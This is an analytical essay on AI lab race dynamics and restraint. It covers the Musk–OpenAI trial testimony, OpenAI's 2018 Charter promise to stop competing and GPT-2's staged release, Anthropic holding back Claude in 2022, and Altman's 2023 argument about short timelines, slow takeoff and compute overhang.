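The same month, Musk explained to 50 or 60 employees why he was leaving. Joshua Achiam, then a young safety researcher, testified that Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI aggressively because another company might reach it first and misuse it (The American Bazaar, 2026). Lopatto (2026) reports that Achiam asked whether racing Google was really a good idea, and that Musk snapped and called him a jackass. Musk denied this in court but, according to TokenFeed, conceded that he might have said "Don't be a jackass."

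Achiam still works for OpenAI, which Musk was suing, so he had a motive to make Musk look reckless. Some physical evidence supports his account. *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court* describes a trophy shaped like a donkey's rear end that two colleagues, one of them Dario Amodei, gave Achiam. Its inscription urges him never to stop being "a jackass for safety".

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that what Musk ultimately cared about was winning the AI race with Google. Altman also cared about competing with Google. In October 2020, long after Musk had left the board, Altman texted him that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars.

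The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court never had to decide whose account of the founding was right. Two months later, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had ended up speeding up the race. Musk now owns a competitor and has reasons to criticize OpenAI, but Mallaby's account of how ChatGPT ended Google's caution also supports his claim. The founders had more success with their other aim of keeping Google from having powerful AI to itself, which OpenAI and Anthropic now prevent.

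Musk acted on the 2015 argument again when he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, shortly after signing the pause letter of March 2023. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't disclosed his plans, Musk replied that the letter was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

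## OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing, and the staged release of GPT-2

In January 2018 Brockman assured Musk that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race. Three months later OpenAI made a similar promise publicly in its Charter, a short statement of principles. It worried that the late stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The two sides would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

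Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, presented the Charter to a House subcommittee that month as the document that governed how the lab approached its mission (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018).

### What stepping aside would achieve

When a lab stops competing, the leader can take more care. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, with enmity at 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over its closest rival. If three teams have abilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the leader's safety level is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the second team stops, the closest rival is the team at 0.3, so the leader's safety level can rise to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. If the second team's staff also join the leader and raise its ability to 0.9, the chance falls to 40 percent.

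The promise helps only if the leading developer expects OpenAI to stop competing. A developer that expects OpenAI to keep racing still has to cut its precautions. Both sides therefore need to know in advance when the promise applies, but OpenAI left nearly all of its terms undefined.

### Who decides when the promise applies

OpenAI didn't explain whose values a project had to share, or what would prove that it was safety-conscious. In 2018 DeepMind was the obvious candidate. But Sutskever and Brockman, who feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, could have accepted that DeepMind was careful and still refused to help it because they distrusted its aims. The promise also gave OpenAI no reason to stop racing if the leading project was neither careful nor well-meaning, which would be the most dangerous kind of rival.

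The trigger is a forecast about work that the other project probably keeps secret. OpenAI would have to guess from published results or persuade the rival to show its unreleased models. Even afterwards it would be hard to tell whether the forecast had been right, since something with a 60 percent chance fails to happen two times in five. OpenAI's definition of AGI came with no test either. (The scaling policies of 2023 did attach tests to their thresholds.)

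In a close race, it may also be unclear which lab is ahead. Both may have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and each may expect to finish first. If both had made OpenAI's promise, each could wait for the other to step aside.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing could mean ending all large training runs or only those aimed at AGI, and its promise to assist the other project could mean anything from lending a few researchers to handing over every chip. The other project would also have to want the help. OpenAI didn't say who would decide these questions, which in practice left them to its own leaders, who had the most to lose from deciding that the promise applied.

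OpenAI was more precise about AGI when money depended on it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the term through OpenAI's deals with Microsoft. Microsoft was to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Profit is a strange measure of intelligence, but OpenAI could have asked a similar panel to judge whether the Charter's trigger had been met.

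### Staying at the cutting edge

The Charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over what AGI does to society. Clark similarly argued to Congress that if the United States led the development of AI, it could coordinate the world's response.

A lab can hold both commitments if it competes while AGI is far off and stops when a careful rival gets close. Competing early also makes the later promise more useful, because a lab far behind the frontier has little help to offer and can't easily tell how close the leader is. OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI, so coming second wouldn't have to count as failure.

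But the promise covers only the last stage of AGI development, and stopping then can't undo the effects of competing earlier. Strong results from one lab show the others what is possible and draw money into the field, which may bring that last stage closer for everybody. Safety researchers can therefore lose time for their work long before any project is two years from AGI.

Staying at the frontier also made it harder for OpenAI to stop. In July 2019, as Willison recounts, OpenAI said that its increasingly powerful systems required a lot of capital, and that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover the cost, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. A lab that pays for its research this way will have investors and customers who object if it stops. OpenAI anticipated this problem in its Charter, where it said it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimize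 conflicts of interest, but the Charter contains no mechanism for doing so.

### GPT-2 and the reasons for holding it back

Ten months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI tried a much smaller kind of restraint. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), trained on 8 million web pages. On familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. It also sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

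OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. So it withheld the model, the training code and the dataset, and released a much smaller version with a technical paper. It cited its Charter, which said it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. Clark had already told Congress that developers should "think twice" before releasing anything that others could easily put to bad use.

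OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit who did so first and to give the field more time for discussion. It wasn't sure the decision was right, and called it an experiment. It also thought nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole", and it didn't try to slow that progress.

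In May OpenAI turned the refusal into what it called a staged release, with larger versions following over time:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released version | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.56 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest as 117 and 345 million.) Selected partners could study the larger versions before the public got them.

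### What researchers learned in nine months

Four research institutions signed up to analyze GPT-2. Cornell University studied how easily its text fooled people, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output.

OpenAI reported in August that in one Cornell experiment, 72 percent of readers in one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. By November, Cornell also had credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes of the model: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model.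 That is sensible if the previous version is already public and has done little harm. But a lab that compares each model only with its last release, and never with releasing nothing, may find every step small and still eventually release a dangerous model.

The Middlebury team showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their purposes. After further training on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist or anarchist material, the model produced synthetic propaganda for each ideology.

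Detection turned out to be hard. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 percent or more. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1,000 of them written by a machine. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds would catch 950 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,950 posts by people. A detector that is right 99.9 percent of the time would catch 999 and wrongly flag 999.

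By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found nobody doing so. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

### What outsiders built meanwhile

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling were among those who rebuilt it. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Their full-size version needed about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided, and it predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most datasets. They tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers about the details, without success. They put their model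 online for anyone to use more than two months before OpenAI released its own full-size version.

Reproducing the model could be painful. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, another outsider's account, calls Google's software documentation a "Kafkaesque nightmare". But poor documentation would do little to stop a determined propagandist.

The Brown students also had to assemble their own version of OpenAI's training data, starting, as OpenAI had, from links shared on Reddit. Their version became a standard resource. Four years later, people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

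Some developers followed OpenAI's example. Grover's creators released it in stages, Hugging Face decided against releasing the large GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. These decisions did not stop new models from getting larger. By August Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the version OpenAI was still withholding.

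### Whether the delay was worth it

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected reactions six months after OpenAI first withheld the full model. Some researchers had dismissed that decision as a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising text written by similar models. OpenAI's partners could do such work on the full model, but most researchers could not. OpenAI moved towards Cohen's view in November, when it said it was releasing the full version partly to help with detection.

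Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, didn't think the staged release had been particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but thought it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned the fanfare. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group OpenAI belonged to, considered the release a useful experiment because it had made the field debate how to publish risky research.

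The delay seems to have gained about six months, from February until the Brown students' model appeared in late August. Researchers used the time well, measuring how persuasive the text was and how badly detectors performed, and several labs got some practice in coordinating a release. It is much less clear that the delay prevented any harm. In November, OpenAI had still found no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that holding the model back worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second is more likely, since half-size and full-size versions were both available by the end of August.

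GPT-2 was also an easy model to hold back. OpenAI was not yet selling products, and MIT Technology Review wrote that the episode had suddenly brought the lab to public attention. Keeping the Charter's promise would be harder, because OpenAI would have to give up building AGI, which was the lab's purpose.

Later writers discussed two weaknesses of staged release. The first is that a partner who needs OpenAI's permission to see the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors can report unflattering results without fear of losing access. The second is that the lab must keep the model from leaking. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability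 AI first offered only through its own servers. Its weights (the parameters anyone needs to run it) leaked 12 days later. The research that a staged release is supposed to allow can take months or years.

OpenAI later treated its fears about GPT-2 as overblown, in a safety post described by Fortune (2025). It explained that when it released GPT-2, it had expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare is to practise by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead who had signed the 2019 announcement, accused the company of rewriting its history.

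The announcement supports Brundage's account, since the reasons it gives are spam, fake news and impersonation, and it doesn't mention a jump to AGI. But OpenAI also wanted practice at handling high-stakes research. Clark told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the field would need many "historical examples" of this if it was going to build AGI, and that OpenAI was generating one. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic, looking back on the decision. Clark compares such predictions to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Willison adds that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, a 2,500th of the Brown students' bill.

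### The promise in 2026

By 2026 the charter's two-year trigger no longer seemed remote. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises an argument that OpenAI had already met the condition, because Altman's predictions put AGI about two years away and OpenAI's models ranked behind Anthropic's and Google's on public leaderboards. On this argument, OpenAI should stop competing and help one of them.

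This argument infers too much about AGI from a leaderboard. Leaderboards compare released models on present tasks, and a small lead there doesn't mean a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Altman presumably also counted OpenAI among the labs that might build it. Legg gave the whole field an even chance of reaching "minimal AGI" by 2028, so he must have given any particular lab a lower chance unless he expected several to succeed at almost the same time. If Brockman was right that the AGI era began with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had reached AGI first and no rival could trigger the promise any more. As long as OpenAI alone judges whether the promise's conditions have been met, it can keep competing without clearly breaking the promise.

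On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He called the old worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to its later policy of releasing models step by step so that society can adapt. The closest passage to the 2018 promise is under resilience, where Altman expected that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work".

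That is broader than the Charter's promise in one way, because OpenAI might hold back even when no rival was ahead, and several labs might do so together. But Altman only expects this to happen, whereas the 2018 Charter made a commitment. He didn't say what would trigger it, and nothing in the passage would require OpenAI to let another lab finish first.

According to a comparison of the two texts on index.vn, the Charter mentions AGI 12 times, the new principles mention it twice, and the new commitments are vaguer. The comparison also infers that OpenAI would put competitiveness ahead of making AI available to everyone. As evidence, it quotes Altman saying he could imagine trading "some empowerment for more resilience", but his examples of resilience were defences against engineered pathogens and cyberattacks rather than competitiveness.

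Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but his post doesn't mention the Charter or explain why the promise to stop competing is missing. The next day, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which Microsoft's licence runs to 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run to 2030 regardless of progress in the technology. Willison took this to mean that their AGI clause no longer applied.

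OpenAI left the Charter online after it published the new principles. On 24 June 2026 the page still included the promise, and OpenAI still described the Charter there as the principles "we use" to carry out the mission. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) had named the five new principles as the guide to its work in a policy agenda. If a careful rival came close to AGI, OpenAI's leaders could cite either text.

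## Anthropic in 2022: a finished model held back

The people who left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic wanted to keep building larger models. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei called their plan a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety. They had been pursuing this approach inside a larger organisation and wanted a company that could make every strategic decision with it in mind. He told Fortune (2023) that the group believed models would keep improving with more compute, but that compute alone would not give them the right values.

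### Why they left OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders also believed in scaling, but Amodei doubted that they would be careful enough with the results. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that he and his future co-founders didn't feel the leadership was taking safety seriously. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that there had been no single turning point, and that "we wanted to work with people we trusted". In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, Amodei wouldn't say whether he had distrusted anyone at OpenAI, but a person who spoke with him in 2020 said that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman.

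Some of the distrust came from OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft. Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, that Altman's lack of openness about the deal alarmed Amodei, who thought such behaviour in someone building AGI could endanger humanity. The Information reports that Amodei and others thought OpenAI was commercialising its technology too quickly. The founders also had more ordinary grievances. A Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by To Vima, describes years of quarrels over power and credit. When Altman asked Amodei to stay, Amodei answered that he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman.

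In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company tries to improve the world by selling products, while a public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market, so his complaint about pace was mostly about products. Hao summarizes his view as speeding up AI development while holding back its adoption. Amodei had a chance to act on that view within two years.

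### Claude before ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 employees and a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune, but chose to keep testing the model internally. About three months later, on 30 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

The length of the delay depends on when Claude was ready. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published the month Claude launched, that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022, which would make the delay close to a year. Amodei has put the delay at roughly six months, which fits a model that was ready around the end of August.

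He was worried about a race before the decision. In the podcast interview of March 2022 he said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead", building models much bigger than other labs' or adding to the hype about giant models. A year later the company said that it generally didn't publish research on capabilities, because it didn't want to speed up progress on them, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating them. It had first used Claude for safety research, and had begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

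Amodei gave another reason in 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had been unsure of the model's safety properties as well as unsure whether it wanted to start a race. Anthropic's 2023 explanation didn't mention doubts about the model's safety. In February 2026, according to NDTV, he again cited racing, saying he had feared an "arms race" that would leave too little time to build these systems safely. The concern about racing is the better documented motive, since he had voiced it before anyone knew how ChatGPT would turn out.

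### What Anthropic gave up

Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said in 2026 that it was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months after its launch, according to Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023).

Nobody can say how many of those users Claude would have attracted. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even OpenAI, as Willison noted in a summary of Roose's column. Amodei could hardly have known in August 2022 how much he was giving up, so the sacrifice looks larger now than it would have then.

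Holding back the model didn't cripple Anthropic. By April 2023 the company was raising $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, according to documents described by AIwire (2023). Two years later it was on track for $2 billion in annual revenue, much of it from businesses and programmers.

### Why stay near the frontier at all

Anthropic could have avoided this dilemma by studying other people's models, but it wrote in the 2023 essay that a major reason it existed was to do safety research on frontier systems. Some dangers might appear only in models near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model to follow a written set of principles. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers would need them to prove it.

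Abilities can also appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022 Amodei gave the example of adding two three-digit numbers. A model with 5 billion parameters always got the answer wrong, while one with 100 billion got it right 70 or 80 percent of the time. Yet the average error in predicting text fell smoothly as models grew. A researcher who tested only the smaller model would have had little warning that a larger one could add.

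This argument justifies training frontier models only if researchers couldn't learn the same things from a slightly older model or from access to a rival's. The research must also reduce the danger by more than the extra competition increases it. Amodei acknowledged in 2022 that academics could do some of the research into how networks work internally without large models. In 2026 he compared studying alignment on 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The comparison supports his view that safety researchers need strong models, but it also suggests that Anthropic learned little about the dangers it feared most from its extra months with the first Claude.

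Training such models takes a great deal of money, and Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's founders started with no idea how or when they would make any. Some colleagues wanted a non-profit. But Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected frontier models in 2024 to cost about $1 billion each. Hao reports that AI safety funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022. At that rate, one $1 billion model would have used up most of a decade's donations.

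Selling Claude solves that problem if the revenue pays for safety research and customers and investors don't force the company to hurry. Jack Clark, by then an Anthropic co-founder, said the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". Anthropic also gave a trust whose members own no shares the power to elect some of its directors, eventually three out of five. Anthropic's leaders still feel pressure to hurry. When staff worried in February 2025 that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, Amodei told them to take longer over their tests. They took almost a week, a delay he called "painful", and found the model less capable than they had feared.

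Anthropic gave investors a more competitive reason for staying at the frontier, telling them in a 2023 pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reports that Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day and would need to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Reporters obtained the deck a month after the company wrote that it might prefer AI's transformation of society to take centuries. Companies exaggerate when they raise money, but the deck gives a reason to lead the field, while safety research requires only that a lab not fall far behind.

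### A race to the top

Anthropic also hoped to change how its rivals behaved. Amodei wanted AI companies to compete on safety, which he called a "race to the top". He compared the decision about Claude to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would be better off cooperating. With invented scores, one lab's position might look like this:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
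|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Lab is hasty | 4 | 1 |

A lab gains one point by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both labs hurry and get 1 each instead of 3. If customers or regulators penalise haste by two points, the bottom row becomes 2 and −1, and the lab does better by being careful in either case. Any penalty above one point is enough, provided customers and regulators can tell which lab is being careful.

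Amodei cites Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence that this can work, since other companies followed with their own policies within months. But publishing a policy costs much less than delaying a product. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that voluntary commitments like these "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and wanted governments to set the thresholds.

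Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude could not have set much of an example in 2022, because the company wasn't publicizing the model. OpenAI had announced in 2019 that it was withholding GPT-2, and other labs copied the idea. Anthropic explained its own restraint in March 2023, more than three months after the race began. It was more open in April 2026, when it kept a model named Claude Mythos from the public and said it was too dangerous to release (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*).

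Anthropic also planned for the possibility that nobody could make powerful AI safe. It wrote in 2023 that its job would then be to collect evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If making AI safe were nearly impossible, people might instead halt AI progress while they worked on safety. Anthropic promised to act as though it might be in one of these situations until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't, but it didn't say what evidence would be enough. The plan depends on the leaders of a company that makes its money selling models being willing to conclude that nobody should build the next one.

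### The disputed promise about the frontier

Until early 2024 Anthropic's public models trailed OpenAI's best. Claude 2 could take in longer documents than most rivals but was clearly weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it set new industry benchmarks. Perrigo called it the most capable publicly available model by some measures.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022, when Claude was finished but unreleased. Gwern understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to go first.

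Anthropic employees remembered it differently. One who had studied the company's strategy before joining never thought it ruled out advancing the state of the art, and described the idea as thinking carefully about when to release models. Others reportedly said that Anthropic may have stayed behind the frontier for a while but never explicitly committed to doing so. Defenders also argued that Claude 3 hardly advanced the frontier, since it scored below a version of GPT-4 from the previous November on some tests.

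Public statements from the time support the employees' account of the wording. Amodei spoke in 2022 of models "reasonably close to state of the art", and the 2023 essay contains no promise to stay behind. But Anthropic released the first Claude only after others had caught up, which fits Gwern's version, and two people who spoke to Amodei separately formed much the same impression. Most likely, he described a real intention in 2022, his listeners took it for a lasting rule, and the company dropped that intention as competition grew. If so, Anthropic should have told its early backers when the intention changed.

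An unwritten promise would have done little to reduce competitive pressure anyway. Rivals can't rely on something an investor heard in private, and a word like "meaningfully" leaves the company to judge whether its own launches break the promise.

### Whether a careful newcomer makes the race worse

Perrigo reports the criticism that Anthropic adds to dangerous competitive pressure by building frontier models, however good its safety research is. Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which precautions lower a team's score, shows how this could happen. Suppose the leader has an ability of 0.8, its only rival has 0.3 and takes no precautions, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5 without falling behind. If a newcomer with an ability of 0.7 enters and is ready to drop all precautions, the leader must cut its safety level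 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 90 percent.

If the newcomer instead commits to a safety level of 0.6 and the leader believes it, the newcomer's score is only 0.1 and the leader has no reason to cut its precautions. So a careful lab can enter without making the race worse, as long as it is willing to lose. That willingness is hard to reconcile with telling investors that nobody will catch up with the winners.

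Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati report that OpenAI's leaders were shocked when internal tests showed an Anthropic model ahead of theirs at some programming tasks. Safety research can also speed up the race. Hao points out that several of the techniques behind OpenAI's commercial success, including scaling laws and training on human feedback, began as safety projects. Her point is compatible with Anthropic's 2023 argument that work on human feedback had been real safety research and that later methods depended on it.

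In the same essay, the company acknowledged that it must make every effort to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but wrote that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with outdated systems. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, found this unpersuasive because the company had not discussed the strong incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and employees would face, or how its actions would affect other labs. Amodei's fuller reply combines his "race to the top" argument with his view that if careful developers abstain, less careful ones will build the technology anyway. The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Amodei has consulted about his essays, credited Anthropic with good faith but told Bloomberg Businessweek that "if you're racing, it's hard to be safe".

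A fair comparison also has to include what Anthropic's founders would have done if they hadn't started the company. Several of them had helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have moved faster, or they might have persuaded it to be more careful.

### How much time the delay gained

Amodei said in 2026 that holding Claude back "probably" gained the world a few months. If Claude was ready at the end of August 2022, the gain was at most about three months, because ChatGPT started the race at the end of November. Anthropic held Claude back until March 2023, but after ChatGPT's release this could no longer prevent the race.

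Even the three-month figure assumes that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT, which is uncertain because Anthropic was little known. Holding Claude back also didn't remove the pressure on OpenAI. In Willison's summary, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, and Anthropic, with a finished chatbot, could have upstaged it. One commenter later guessed there was about a 30 percent chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

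The delay probably postponed the public race slightly, but there is no sign that it slowed the growth of capabilities. Anthropic kept building stronger models, and rivals that didn't know about Claude had no reason to change their plans. Anthropic's refusal to publish its capabilities research may have slowed other labs more, though nobody has measured the effect.

A later start to the race also had a drawback for safety. ChatGPT's release alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and by July 2023 he was testifying about them to the Senate. If a release of Claude had caused the same alarm in August 2022, governments might have begun work on them three months sooner.

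## OpenAI in 2023: start sooner so that the last stage is slower

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT set off the public race, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by Sam Altman. Altman argued that reaching AGI early could be safer than reaching it late. He thought it neither possible nor desirable to stop AGI forever, because it could do so much good. But he wanted the last stage to go slowly, and he thought an early start made that more likely. He thanked Paul Christiano and Anthropic's Jack Clark, among others, for reviewing drafts.

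### Short timelines and slow takeoff

Altman asked whether AGI would come soon or far in the future, and whether takeoff, from the first AGI to much stronger successors, would be slow or fast. The answers combine into four cases:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | AGI soon, then gradual improvement (OpenAI's "safest quadrant") | AGI soon, then a sudden jump |
| Long timeline | AGI late, then gradual improvement | AGI late, then a sudden jump |

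He attributed the preference for a short timeline and a slow takeoff to "many of us" and did not call it company policy. A short timeline seemed likely to make coordination easier and to leave less of a compute overhang, which would make takeoff slower. A slower takeoff would give researchers more time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and everyone else more time to adapt.

Altman spent only a sentence or two on this argument, so two outsiders tried later in 2023 to reconstruct the full case for it. They didn't work at OpenAI, had no contact with its leaders and weren't fully persuaded. They pointed out that the safest combination is really late AGI with a slow takeoff, since it gives people just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. So a short timeline can't be good in itself, and the argument works only if a slow takeoff becomes much less likely when AGI comes late.

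### How a delay could end in a jump

The mechanism has four steps.

1. Labs agree, or governments force them, to stop training larger models for some years.
2. Chip makers keep producing, and researchers keep finding more efficient methods on small models.
3. When the pause ends, a lab can immediately train a model far larger than its last one.
4. Capabilities skip several levels, and the developers have to make the new model safe using what they learned from a much weaker one.

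Suppose a lab's largest model takes one unit of compute to train and the lab's compute doubles every six months (these figures are invented). Governments then ban larger training runs for two years. If factories keep making chips and the lab keeps installing them, the lab has 16 times as much compute when the ban ends and can go straight from 1 unit to 16. Without the ban, it would have trained models of 2, 4 and 8 units on the way. If chip production also stops, the lab still has one unit when the ban ends, and it resumes its old growth two years late, without a jump.

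Better methods can produce a jump even then. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given result each year, two years of their work is worth a fourfold increase in chips:

| Jump available after a two-year pause | Methods stand still | Methods double in efficiency each year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production stops | None | 4 times |
| Compute doubles every six months | 16 times | 64 times |

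AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures overhang by how many factors of ten a leading lab could quickly add to its training compute. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, a sixteenfold increase (1.2 factors of ten) would cut a model's average error by 13 percent in one step, compared with 3.4 percent for an ordinary doubling.

Even in the bad case, the pause doesn't bring powerful AI any sooner. If models become dangerous at 8 units, that happens in month 18 without the pause and in month 24 with it. People gain six months but lose experience with the 2-unit and 4-unit models, from which they would have learned the most about the dangerous one. Whether the pause is better depends on how much that experience is worth compared with the extra six months.

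### Whether labs would really catch up

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes that after a pause on large training runs, capabilities would quickly and fully catch up to where they would have been without it. Besides chips, labs need algorithms and supporting infrastructure, and a pause could hold those back. A pause would also delay AGI if AGI would otherwise have arrived during it.

One commenter on that post imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia released three new generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. This assumes a new generation every year, but the card in the example came out about two years after its predecessor. At that rate, three years would bring an eightfold gain.

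Historical precedents do little to settle whether AI progress would catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggested that if catch-up growth were certain, it might be better to continue development and hope that scarce compute kept progress smooth. Nobody knew whether it was certain, so the article looked for precedents in other technologies. Treaties limited the great powers' warships between the world wars, and these countries later rearmed. In the discussion of the article, a contributor who examined the total tonnage of their navies found apparent catch-up in the United States and perhaps Italy, but in none of the others.

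Governments could also end a pause gradually, by doubling the limit on training runs every six months. The lab with 16 units would then have to use 2 first. That works as long as everybody obeys, but the growing stock of compute makes cheating faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause together while their compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months.

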